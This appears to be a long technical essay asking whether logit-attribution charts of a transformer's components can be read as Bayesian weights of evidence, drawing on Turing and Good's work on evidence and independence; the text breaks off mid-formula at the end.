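# Explaining a Model's Decision as a Sum of Log-Odds Contributions

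## The argument under examination and the terms it uses

Logit attribution is a family of methods for explaining why a machine-learning model scored one answer higher than another. Each method rewrites a single number that measures the difference as a sum, with one term for each input or for each internal part of the model.

Suppose a user asks a language model whether 91 is divisible by 7, and the model answers "Yes" rather than "No". An analyst runs the model again and records what every part of it computed. The model's two kinds of working part are attention heads and MLP layers. In the analyst's bar chart, the heads in the late layers have a value of +1.6, the heads in the middle layers +0.5, the MLP layers −0.2, and the vector representing the last word of the prompt +0.1. The bars add up to 2.0, which is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

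Those figures are illustrative, but researchers publish charts of this kind. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base twelve sentences, each followed by a made-up label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a thirteenth sentence to label. On average, the log-odds of the right label against the wrong one was 0.68, or odds of about two to one. Attention heads in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66 of this, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies the same breakdown to fifty transformers that sort elliptic curves into two classes, and finds that a single MLP layer contributes 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of moral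 judgments in fourteen models, MLP layers account for roughly three quarters of the preference and attention heads for most of the rest.

Reading such a chart as a list of evidence requires much more justification than the fact that the bars add up. On that reading, the late heads supplied most of the evidence for "Yes", and the MLP layers supplied a little against it.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

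The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. An outcome with probability 0.8 has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to log-odds of 1.39 nats.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.20 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
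| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 to 1 | 13.82 |

Log-odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$. When the log-odds are zero, the two outcomes are equally likely, and swapping the outcomes changes only the sign. Multiplying the odds by a given factor adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting odds.

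Equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability. Adding 2 nats to an outcome at 50 percent raises it to 88 percent, but adding 2 nats at 99 percent raises it by less than one point. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments on the insides of networks, give this as a reason to distrust probability as a measure of what one part of a model does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, make the same objection with a more extreme example. A move from 99 to 99.9999 percent looks negligible on a probability scale, but it requires 9.22 nats, which the network has to produce somewhere.

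### From logits to log-odds

A language model does not compute probabilities directly. For every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of a word) it first computes a raw score, the logit. Statisticians use "logit" for the log-odds themselves, which causes some confusion; in work on neural networks it means the raw score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

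$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of output $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Now divide the probability of one output by that of another. Both have the same denominator, which cancels, and the logarithm undoes the exponentials:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_k} = z_i - z_k$$

The log-odds between two outputs therefore exactly equal their logit difference, however many other outputs there are. Research on the internals of language models routinely uses this identity. For instance, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses it to measure how strongly a model favors one person's name over another's as the next word. A single logit has no fixed meaning, since adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

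The identity holds for a pair of outputs and for nothing wider. Take a model with three possible outputs and logits 2, 1 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The first output against the second has log-odds of 2 − 1 = 1. But the first output against all the rest has odds of 0.58 to 0.42, and log-odds of only 0.31. In symbols the second figure is

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = z_1 - \log\left(e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}\right)$$

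and this is not a linear function of the logits. If the second logit rises from 1 to 2, the log-odds of the first output against the rest fall by 0.62. A further rise from 2 to 3 takes off another 0.81. The log-odds against the second output alone would have dropped by exactly 1 each time.

Wang and colleagues prove that raising a single logit by some amount, with all the others fixed, raises that output's log-odds against everything else by the same amount. Their study measures this wider figure, the log-odds of one answer against the whole remaining vocabulary. But a part of a network usually shifts thousands of logits at once, and then the contributions to the wider figure no longer simply add.

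The narrower figure is also limited because it does not depend on the combined probability of the two outputs. The log-odds between "Yes" and "No" can be 2 whether the model is certain to give one of those answers or puts 99 percent of its probability on "I'm not sure".

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a string of tokens and looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list, of some thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the last vector.

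A sum over parts is possible because each layer modifies the running vector by adding to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the running vector at each position as a "residual stream". It starts as the embedding, and every later part of the network computes something from it and adds the result back in.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works at one position at a time, passing the vector through a bank of simple units called neurons and adding the output to the stream. The original description of the transformer joined the outputs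 of a layer's heads end to end and multiplied them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs together.

The final vector is the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP layer. These parts are the network's components. Wang and colleagues count 1,057 of them in the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama-2: one embedding, 32 heads in each of 32 layers, and 32 MLP layers. An analyst can also treat each neuron as a component.

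The model applies two more operations before softmax. The first is the final normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the older form, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. Llama 2 and other recent models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead. The second operation is the unembedding, a matrix that holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalized vector with that token's direction.

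A logit difference then corresponds to a single direction, the one for "Yes" minus the one for "No". A component's direct contribution, shown as its bar in the chart, is its output multiplied by the learned gain, divided by the scale used in the final normalization, and projected onto that direction. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their account as a complication, but it must be included here because each contribution depends on that scale.

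All of this concerns the computation of one token. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many now do, the step that produces "Yes" is only the last of many. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The models did poorly when they answered directly. In the reasoning transcripts that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the models went back over the letters and wrote down running counts, and the final step gave part of its attention to those counts. A chart of that final step would show the contributions of the heads that retrieved a written count, but not the counting itself, which happened in earlier steps.

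### The argument in five premises

The conclusion under examination is that a chart of direct contributions gives a sound account of the evidence behind a decision. To get there from the arithmetic, one has to accept the following:

1. The log-odds between two outputs is the right quantity to explain, and the terms sum to it.
2. Each term belongs to its own component alone.
3. The term measures what the component did to the decision.
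4. The split is not one arbitrary choice among many.
5. The term measures evidence, meaning a log likelihood ratio.

An engineer using the chart to choose which layers to look at next needs only the first of the five and a rough version of the third, but someone who says that the late heads supplied 1.6 nats of evidence for "Yes" needs all five.

The first premise combines a calculation with a choice of which outputs to compare. Anyone with access to the model can check the calculation. Gao and Gao compared the sum of the terms with the model's own log-odds on every prompt and found an average discrepancy of 0.045 nats in Qwen. The choice matters because comparing "Yes" with "No" can give a quite different answer from comparing "Yes" with everything else, as the three-logit example shows. Heimersheim and Nanda favor comparing two outputs because this cancels whatever helps both equally. For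 example, a component that raises the logit of every personal name by the same amount has no bearing on the choice between "Mary" and "John", so it rightly gets a bar of zero.

Adding up to the right total is a weak requirement, because a chart that gave the entire 2.0 to the first head of the first layer on every question would also meet it. The next three premises are meant to exclude such charts.

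According to the second premise, the late heads' +1.6 depends only on their own output at that final step. If another component had produced a different vector but the late heads' output had stayed the same, their bar would still be +1.6.

The third is a claim about causes. It implies that if the analyst removed the late heads' output, or replaced it with the output from a different question, the log-odds would change by about the amount shown in the chart. Gao and Gao do not make this claim for their own chart. They call the sum an accounting identity and look for causes in separate experiments, in which they remove or replace the outputs of heads and observe the effect on the answer.

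The fourth premise is that there is a reason to prefer the published split over the alternatives, besides its being easy to compute. The same 2.0 nats can be divided by layer, head, neuron or word of the prompt. And when two components contribute 2 nats together but nothing alone, splits of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2 all give the correct total.

The fifth premise uses the word "evidence", which can have an exact sense in probability theory. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. The logarithm of this ratio is the weight of evidence, which *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes as the amount the observation adds to the log-odds of the hypothesis. Suppose that a head produces a certain output three times as often on questions whose true answer is "Yes" as on questions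 whose true answer is "No". Then that output, taken by itself, adds log 3, or 1.10 nats, to the log-odds of "Yes". The fifth premise requires the head's bar to be about 1.10 nats high.

Wang and colleagues come closest to stating this outright. They asked Llama-2 to complete a factual sentence while forbidding it to use one particular word. Forbidding the correct answer cut the odds of that answer more than a thousandfold, compared with forbidding a wrong one. To find out which components were responsible, they started with a run in which a wrong answer was forbidden. They replaced one component's output with its output from the matching run in which the correct answer was forbidden, held every other component's output fixed, and recorded the change in log-odds. They write that if we imagine the model as a Bayesian reasoner that pools information from its components, this change is an average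 log Bayes factor, another name for the log likelihood ratio. They held the other components fixed to make that reading more valid, since the log Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence add.

Bayesian terms also describe models' outward behavior with some success. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say various things, after showing it up to 128 examples of a persona answering such questions. They modeled the log-odds of the model adopting the persona as the sum of a starting value and a log likelihood ratio that grows with the number of examples. Across five personas, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. Their equation treats the examples in the prompt as the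 evidence. The fifth premise applies the same idea inside the network, treating the outputs of individual heads and layers as the evidence.

Testing that directly requires a task where the correct amount of evidence can be calculated. Nobody has such an exact value for the late heads of a large language model, but Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) built a suitable task in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 4,051-parameter transformers on symbols representing a cause with two possible values and two effects, each of which matches the cause with a fixed probability. When that probability is 0.8, one observed effect provides log 4, or 1.39 nats, of evidence about the cause, and two effects that agree provide 2.77. They could then write the network's log-odds as a sum of component outputs, divided by the final normalization scale, and compare the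 result with the exact value.

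## Weight of evidence and when weights can be added

In Mohammadpour and Franke's task, two effects that agree provide exactly twice as much evidence as one. Evidence does not always double. For example, two newspapers that print the same agency story are barely better evidence than one. While working on ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing wrote down a condition under which pieces of evidence can be added, and the fifth premise depends heavily on it.

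### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after an observation $E$:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The same rule holds for the negation, not-$H$. Divide one equation by the other, and $P(E)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

On the left are the posterior odds, the odds of $H$ after the observation. They equal the prior odds, the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus

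$$W(H:E)=\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}$$

This is the weight of evidence. The notation is I. J. Good's, and the colon stands for "provided by". Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, as he describes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). The weight is positive when the observation is more probable if $H$ is true than if it is false, negative when it is less probable, and zero when it is equally probable either way. Exchanging $H$ and not-$H$ reverses the sign.

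### Turing's example

Turing gives an example in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that the British government kept secret for decades and that was published in a typeset edition in 2015. In the example, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds that a particular dead man died of it are 1 to 4. Turing conceded that the figures were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". An investigator learns three facts about the man and has statistics on how common each one is.

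| Fact | Probability if he died of heart failure | Probability if he died of something else | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in his bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |

The three ratios multiply to 64, and 64 times the prior odds of 1/4 is 16. The odds that heart failure killed him are now 16 to 1, so the probability has risen from 20 percent to 94 percent.

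Turing did this calculation in logarithms because a cipher problem could require multiplying thousands of factors. His unit was the deciban, which multiplies the odds by $10^{1/10}$, or about 1.26, and equals 0.23 nats. Good thought it was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. The name comes from Banbury, where the scoring sheets for a codebreaking procedure called Banburismus were printed. The three facts contribute 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, for a total of 18.1. Adding the prior odds of 1 to 4, which are −6.0 decibans, gives 12.1 decibans, or posterior odds of about 16 to 1.

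So the evidence totals 18.1 decibans, and the final log-odds are 12.1 decibans. A chart of direct contributions splits up the final log-odds. If the model does behave like a Bayesian reasoner, the bars include its prior odds as well as the evidence, but the chart's arithmetic doesn't show where the prior odds are.

The multiplication assumes, as Turing spelled out, that the three facts are independent of one another among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who died of other causes. For example, once we know whether a man died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor must not change the probability that he died in bed.

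This might fail because "something else" covers both long illnesses and accidents, and a man with a long illness is more likely than a healthy one both to sleep downstairs and to die in bed. In an extreme case that keeps all of Turing's percentages, a quarter of the men who die of something else have a long illness. All of these men die in bed, and one in five sleeps on the ground floor. The other three quarters die in accidents, none of them in bed, and all had upstairs bedrooms. The proportion who die in bed is still 1/4 and the proportion with a ground-floor bedroom is still 1/20, but the proportion with both is 1/20 instead of the 1/80 that multiplication gives. The two facts together are then worth 8.2 decibans rather than 14.3, and the final odds fall from 16:1 to 4:1, even though the facts are still independent among the men who died of heart failure.

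Turing met the same problem in a real application, breaking a Vigenère cipher. This cipher moves each letter of a message along the alphabet by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. If the codebreaker writes out the message in rows as long as the keyword, all the letters in one column have moved by the same amount. To test whether the key letter for the first column was B, Turing took prior odds of 1 to 25 and added a weight for each of the nine letters in the column. The weights totalled −8.5 decibans, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 177. Turing remarked that treating the letters as independent was "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation". The error arises under the alternative hypothesis, that the key letter is not B. The key letter is then one of 25 others, and the first letter in the column is a clue to which one, so it changes what to expect of the second letter.

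### Why the measure has to be a logarithm

Turing adopted the logarithm for convenience, but Good argued in his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence* that a sensible measure of evidence could hardly take any other form.

Good started from two requirements. First, the weight that $E$ provides for $H$ may depend only on the probability of $E$ if $H$ is true and its probability if $H$ is false. In a trial, these are the probabilities of the evidence given guilt and given innocence. Good could not see what else might be relevant to the weight, and the prior probability of guilt in particular is not relevant. Second, the weight and the prior probability of $H$ together must determine the posterior probability of $H$.

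Write $p$ for $P(E\mid H)$, $q$ for $P(E\mid\neg H)$ and $x$ for the prior probability of $H$. Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{(p/q)\,x}{(p/q)\,x+(1-x)}$$

The posterior depends on $p$ and $q$ only through their ratio, and it rises as the ratio rises. For any given prior, an observation with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 therefore gives the same posterior as one with probabilities 0.004 and 0.001. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (Heckerman, 2013) explicitly requires that more weight always give a higher posterior. Under this condition, the two observations must have equal weight, and weight must be an increasing function of $p/q$ alone.

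Additivity determines which function of the likelihood ratio to use as the weight of evidence. Good wanted the weight of two pieces of evidence to be the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. By the product rule of probability, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the ratio for the first times the ratio for the second given the first. The function must therefore turn products into sums, and the only increasing functions that do this are logarithms. The base of the logarithm sets the unit.

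Additivity would not have been enough without the other requirements, because terms can sum exactly to the change they are meant to explain and still fail as weights. The rise in probability, $P(H\mid E)-P(H)$, which the philosopher Paul Horwich had proposed as a measure of support, is additive, because the total rise is the rise from the first piece of evidence plus the further rise from the second. But it assigns the same value, 1/4, to a move from 1/2 to 3/4 and to a move from 3/4 to complete certainty. From a prior of 0.9, no evidence could raise the probability by 1/4, because it would have to reach 1.15. The same observation can also produce different rises, depending on the prior.

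Heckerman arrived at the same measure without assuming additivity. Heckerman first required that three pieces of evidence give the same total whether the first two are combined and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Any continuous rule for combining updates that meets this requirement and increases with each of its inputs is ordinary addition on some scale. Heckerman then required that when two pieces are independent both given $H$ and given not-$H$, the update from one should not depend on the other. Only the likelihood ratio and monotonic functions of it meet these requirements.

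Before Turing, the philosopher C. S. Peirce used the phrase "weight of evidence" for the logarithm in 1878. According to *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), he chose it because these quantities add like weights on a scale. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the formula for the ratio in 1921. Turing seems to have worked it out alone, and he answered "I suppose so" when Good remarked that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem.

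The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, in a comment printed with Good's survey, objected that one observation can count under this measure as evidence both for and against the same belief. For example, two coins may each be fair but linked, so that both land heads only 5 percent of the time. Once the first lands heads, "both landed heads" and "the second landed heads" are equivalent, with odds of 1 to 9. But the observation raised the odds of "both landed heads" from 1 to 19 and lowered the odds of "the second landed heads" from even, so it counted for one claim and against the other. Good replied that the two claims were not equivalent before the toss and started from different odds. His reply seems right to me to the extent that weight measures a change, but it also means that a positive weight, however large, does not by itself make a hypothesis probable.

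### Two rules for adding weights

The additivity in Good's derivation is the chain rule:

$$W(H:E\ \&\ F)=W(H:E)+W(H:F\mid E)$$

The last term is the weight that $F$ provides to someone who already knows $E$:

$$W(H:F\mid E)=\log\frac{P(F\mid H\ \&\ E)}{P(F\mid \neg H\ \&\ E)}$$

The chain rule holds for any two pieces of evidence, however closely related, as long as none of the probabilities is zero. It extends to any number of pieces if each one's weight is calculated given all the pieces already counted.

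Turing's sum for the dead man used something simpler, with each weight worked out as if the other facts did not exist:

$$W(H:E\ \&\ F)=W(H:E)+W(H:F)$$

This simple sum is correct when $F$ is independent of $E$ both given $H$ and given not-$H$, because knowing $E$ then changes neither of the probabilities in the weight of $F$. Without this independence, the sum is correct only if $E$ happens to change both probabilities by the same factor.

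Two short cases show how far wrong it can go, and in which directions.

Suppose a witness identifies a suspect, and such witnesses do so with probability 0.8 if the suspect is guilty and 0.2 if the suspect is innocent. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the testimony is worth 6 decibans. A second witness, who repeats whatever the first one says, then makes the same identification. This testimony would also be worth 6 decibans on its own. But once the first witness has spoken, the second's statement is certain whether or not the suspect is guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Together the testimonies are worth 6 decibans, but adding their separate weights gives 12. With even prior odds, the correct posterior odds are 4 to 1, while the sum would give 16 to 1. More generally, Good (2003) notes in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* that a second use of the same evidence has a weight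 of zero.

Partial copying also removes most of the weight of the second witness's evidence. If the second witness copies the first half the time and otherwise gives an honest, independent account, then after a first identification the probability of a second is 0.9 under guilt and 0.6 under innocence. The ratio is 1.5, or 1.8 decibans, which is 70 percent less than a fully independent second witness would add.

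In the other case, the evidence is two bits, each 0 or 1. Under both hypotheses each bit alone is a fair coin toss, so each has a weight of zero, and the sum of their weights is also zero. But the two bits agree with probability 0.9 under $H$ and 0.1 under not-$H$. The probability that both bits are 1 is therefore 0.45 under $H$ and 0.05 under not-$H$. The ratio is 9, so observing this pair has a weight of 9.5 decibans, or 2.2 nats. If the bits disagree, the pair has a weight of −9.5 decibans.

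Checking whether the pieces of evidence are correlated does not reliably catch such cases, since *Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) notes that independence does not imply conditional independence or the reverse. The earlier examples show both failures. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, all four combinations of the two bits have probability 1/4, so the bits are uncorrelated, but the simple sum is wrong. In Mohammadpour and Franke's task, two effects that each match the cause with probability 0.8 agree 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They are correlated, but the simple sum is right because the whole correlation comes from the shared cause.

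### How the order of counting changes the credit

The chain rule always gives the correct total, but it is much less helpful for working out how much each piece of evidence contributed. The table shows each piece's credit in decibans for a given order of counting, with the simple sum for comparison. The last two rows use the altered version of Turing's example, where long illness links the bed and the bedroom.

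| Evidence, in order of counting | First piece | Second piece | Total | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness and full copier, either order | 6.02 | 0 | 6.02 | 12.04 |
| Witness and half-time copier, either order | 6.02 | 1.76 | 7.78 | 12.04 |
| Two bits that agree, either order | 0 | 9.54 | 9.54 | 0 |
| Death in bed, then ground-floor bedroom | 4.26 | 3.98 | 8.24 | 14.26 |
| Ground-floor bedroom, then death in bed | 10.00 | −1.76 | 8.24 | 14.26 |

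With the copied testimony, the witness counted first gets all the weight, while with the two bits, the bit counted second gets it. In the last two rows, the weight of the death in bed changes sign. It is evidence for heart failure if we know nothing about the bedroom, but evidence against it if we already know that the man slept downstairs, because among the men who slept downstairs in this version, all those who died of something else died in bed, but only two thirds of those who died of heart failure did.

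Each of these allocations correctly answers a different question about what a piece of evidence adds to what one already knows. Averaging over both orders, the idea behind Shapley values, would give 3 decibans to each witness in the case of full copying and 4.8 to each bit.

This matters for the chart of direct contributions because it has one bar per component. The fifth premise requires each bar to equal the weight of that component's output taken by itself, and the bars must also sum to the total. Both can be true only if the separate weights add up to the total weight, and the only general reason they would is that the components' outputs are independent given each answer. A transformer's design doesn't ensure this independence. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so two of them can easily respond to the same feature of the question, like the witness and the copier.

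A chart could instead follow the chain rule, with each bar showing what a component adds to those already counted. The fixed sequence of a network's layers doesn't settle the order of the bars, because the heads within a layer run in parallel and the chain rule is just as valid for an order that starts at the last layer. Good similarly advised jurors that the order in which they hear the evidence is not entirely relevant, and that it may help to imagine hearing it in a different order.

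### More than two hypotheses

So far we have considered only one hypothesis and its negation. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and with more than two possibilities the conditions for simply adding the weights are much harder to meet.

The problem came up in early expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules written by specialists. Duda, Hart and Nilsson had proposed multiplying the odds of each hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, assuming that the pieces were independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (Johnson, 1985) shows that if this assumption holds for every hypothesis in a list of three or more, exactly one of which is true, then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis, and all the others have a weight of zero for that hypothesis.

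The proof is short. For two pieces of evidence, Johnson wrote out the independence conditions for each of the $n$ hypotheses and added the equations together. The result is

$$(n-2)\,P(E_1)\,P(E_2)=(n-2)\,P(E_1\,\&\,E_2)$$

With $n=2$ both sides are zero and the equation has no force. With three or more hypotheses, it makes $E_1$ and $E_2$ independent overall. Putting that back into the condition for a single hypothesis $H_i$ gives

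$$\left[P(E_1)-P(E_1\mid H_i)\right]\left[P(E_2)-P(E_2\mid H_i)\right]=0$$

One of the brackets must be zero, which means that the piece of evidence in it is irrelevant to $H_i$.

Johnson traced the problem to the assumption of independence given the negation, and illustrated it with two measuring instruments. If the instruments' errors are independent, their readings are independent given any particular true value. But if one knows only that the true value is *not* some particular number, the readings are still strongly related, because both depend on the true value.

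A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and each instrument gives the right value with probability 0.8 and each wrong value with probability 0.1. Both instruments read 2. As evidence for 1 against 2, each reading has a weight of −9.0 decibans and the pair −18.1, which is the sum of the two weights, apart from rounding. As evidence for 1 against "anything else", each reading has a weight of −6.5 decibans and the pair −15.1, but the sum of the two weights is −13.1.

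This is another reason to explain the log-odds between two outputs, as the first premise does, rather than the log-odds of one output against the rest of the vocabulary. Good had a separate notation for such comparisons, $W(H/H':E)$, the weight in favor of $H$ as against $H'$. Comparing "Yes" with "No" requires independence given each of those two answers, but no assumption about the rest of the vocabulary.

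That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the double independence usually requires both hypotheses to be simple, meaning that each one completely fixes the probabilities of the evidence. The statistician Herman Rubin raised this point with Good after the lecture on which the survey is based. "The true value is 2" is a simple hypothesis, but "the answer is Yes" is not, because it covers every question with that answer. In the example about 91 and 7, it covers 84, 91 and 98, and the outputs of two heads may both vary with the number in the prompt. The outputs would then be related given "Yes" for the same reason that the two instruments are related given "not 1".

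### Turing's checks on a claimed weight

Turing also found properties that every correct set of weights must have, whatever the evidence is. These properties make it possible to test a claimed weight without knowing the true one.

The best known concerns the likelihood ratio itself. Suppose $H$ is false, and average the ratio in its favor over everything one might observe. The average is exactly 1. Each possible observation $E_i$ occurs with probability $P(E_i\mid\neg H)$, which cancels the denominator of the ratio:

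$$\sum_i P(E_i\mid\neg H)\,\frac{P(E_i\mid H)}{P(E_i\mid\neg H)}=\sum_i P(E_i\mid H)=1$$

Good illustrated this with a die that may be loaded to give a six one third of the time. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so it multiplies the odds of loading by 2. Any other number has probability 2/3 against 5/6 and multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is in fact fair, the average factor is

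$$\tfrac16\times 2+\tfrac56\times\tfrac45=\tfrac13+\tfrac23=1$$

Good recommended this as a check on calculated likelihood ratios. If someone had set the factor for the other numbers to 0.9 by mistake, the average would be 1.08, which would reveal the error.

Although the average factor is 1, the evidence is still informative on average, as the logarithms show. A six is worth 3.0 decibans and any other number −1.0, so the average throw gives −0.3 decibans for loading if the die is fair and +0.4 if it is loaded. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* credits Turing with the general result that the expected weight for a true hypothesis is never negative, and is zero only if the experiment is irrelevant. It also states that the probability that a false hypothesis receives a factor of $g$ or more is at most $1/g$. Correct weights will therefore give 20 decibans or more to a false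 hypothesis at most one time in a hundred.

The check catches double counting. If the suspect is innocent, the first witness identifies the suspect with probability 0.2, which gives a factor of 4, and does not with probability 0.8, which gives a factor of 1/4. The average factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. An analyst who also counts the full copier as an independent witness gets factors of 16 and 1/16, and the average becomes 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 3.25.

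The check does not catch the opposite error. An analyst who weighs each of the two bits separately gets a weight of zero every time, so every factor is 1, the average is 1, and the analysis passes. Zero is the correct weight for someone who has looked at only one bit. The check can detect weights that are wrong for the evidence used, but not evidence that the analyst has left out.

One could test the late heads' bar in a chart of direct contributions by raising $e$ to the bar's height on each of a representative set of questions whose true answer is "No", then averaging the results. If the bar is the log likelihood ratio of what those heads produced, the average will be 1, up to sampling error. Courts and forensic laboratories have developed related tests for the likelihood ratios they use.

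Turing's other check is on the variance of the total weight. When many small independent pieces of evidence are added, their total weight is roughly normally distributed. If the total weight for a true hypothesis is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ in nats, its variance must be $2\mu$.

A weight is itself a piece of evidence. Someone who hears only that the total weight is $x$ should change the log-odds by exactly $x$, so the value $x$ must be $e^x$ times as probable under $H$ as under not-$H$. If the total weight is normally distributed under $H$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its density under not-$H$ is therefore that normal density multiplied by $e^{-x}$. Completing the square shows that this product is $e^{\sigma^2/2-\mu}$ times a normal density with the same variance and mean $\mu-\sigma^2$. A probability density integrates to 1, so the constant $e^{\sigma^2/2-\mu}$ must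 be 1. This gives $\sigma^2=2\mu$ and a mean of $-\mu$ under not-$H$.

In decibans, the standard deviation of the weight of evidence is about three times the square root of its mean. Good worked through an experiment with an expected weight of 16 decibans, a factor of 40 in favor of the true hypothesis, and a standard deviation of about 12. One time in six, the experiment yields less than 4 decibans, a factor of only 2.5. About one time in 740, it produces a factor of more than 100 in favor of the false hypothesis. Good later called this result "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily sound evidence can mislead.

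The theorem can detect exaggerated totals. If an analyst's totals are all twice as large as they should be, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the variance is four times the mean instead of twice. This check applies only where the totals are close to normally distributed.

The average-factor check can fail in practice even when the weights are correct. In the same example, when the hypothesis is false and the expected weight against it is 16 decibans, the typical factor in its favor is 1/40, but the average must be 1. About 91 percent of that average comes from the 9 percent of cases in which the evidence favors the wrong side. A modest sample can easily contain too few of these cases, and its average will then be well below 1. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (Okada, 2026) shows that for some pairs of hypotheses the variance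 of the factor is infinite.

Okada's remedy is to average square roots. If $f$ is the factor in favor of $H$, the average of $\sqrt{f}$ when $H$ is false must equal the average of $1/\sqrt{f}$ when $H$ is true. Good had already listed this identity as an example of a more general one. Okada adds a proof that both quantities always have the same variance, which never exceeds 1, and that no other power of $f$ has this guarantee. Okada's version requires both cases in which $H$ is true and cases in which it is false, while Turing's requires only the latter. For Good's die, both averages are 0.981.

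## The weight of evidence of a model's inputs

Turing's table for the dead man is a small machine-learning model. Replacing his guessed percentages with frequencies counted from hospital records would make it a naive Bayes classifier. For a classifier this simple, we can tell from the formulas alone whether its terms are weights of evidence. This is harder to tell for other classifiers, and harder still for a language model given a prompt.

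### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

A classifier's input consists of features, such as a patient's temperature or whether the patient has a cough. During training, naive Bayes estimates how common each value of each feature is within each class. Suppose there are two possible classes, and $H$ is the hypothesis that a new case belongs to the first. Naive Bayes starts from the prior log-odds of $H$ and adds one term for the value $x_i$ of each feature:

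$$\log\frac{P(H\mid x)}{P(\neg H\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid H)}{P(x_i\mid\neg H)}$$

By construction, the sum is the prior log-odds plus a weight of evidence for each feature. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent within each class. When they are not, each weight is still correct for its feature alone, but the total is usually wrong.

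For measurements, the usual choice is Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits a normal distribution to each feature in each class. If the distributions have mean $\mu_1$ under $H$, mean $\mu_0$ under not-$H$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, the feature's weight is

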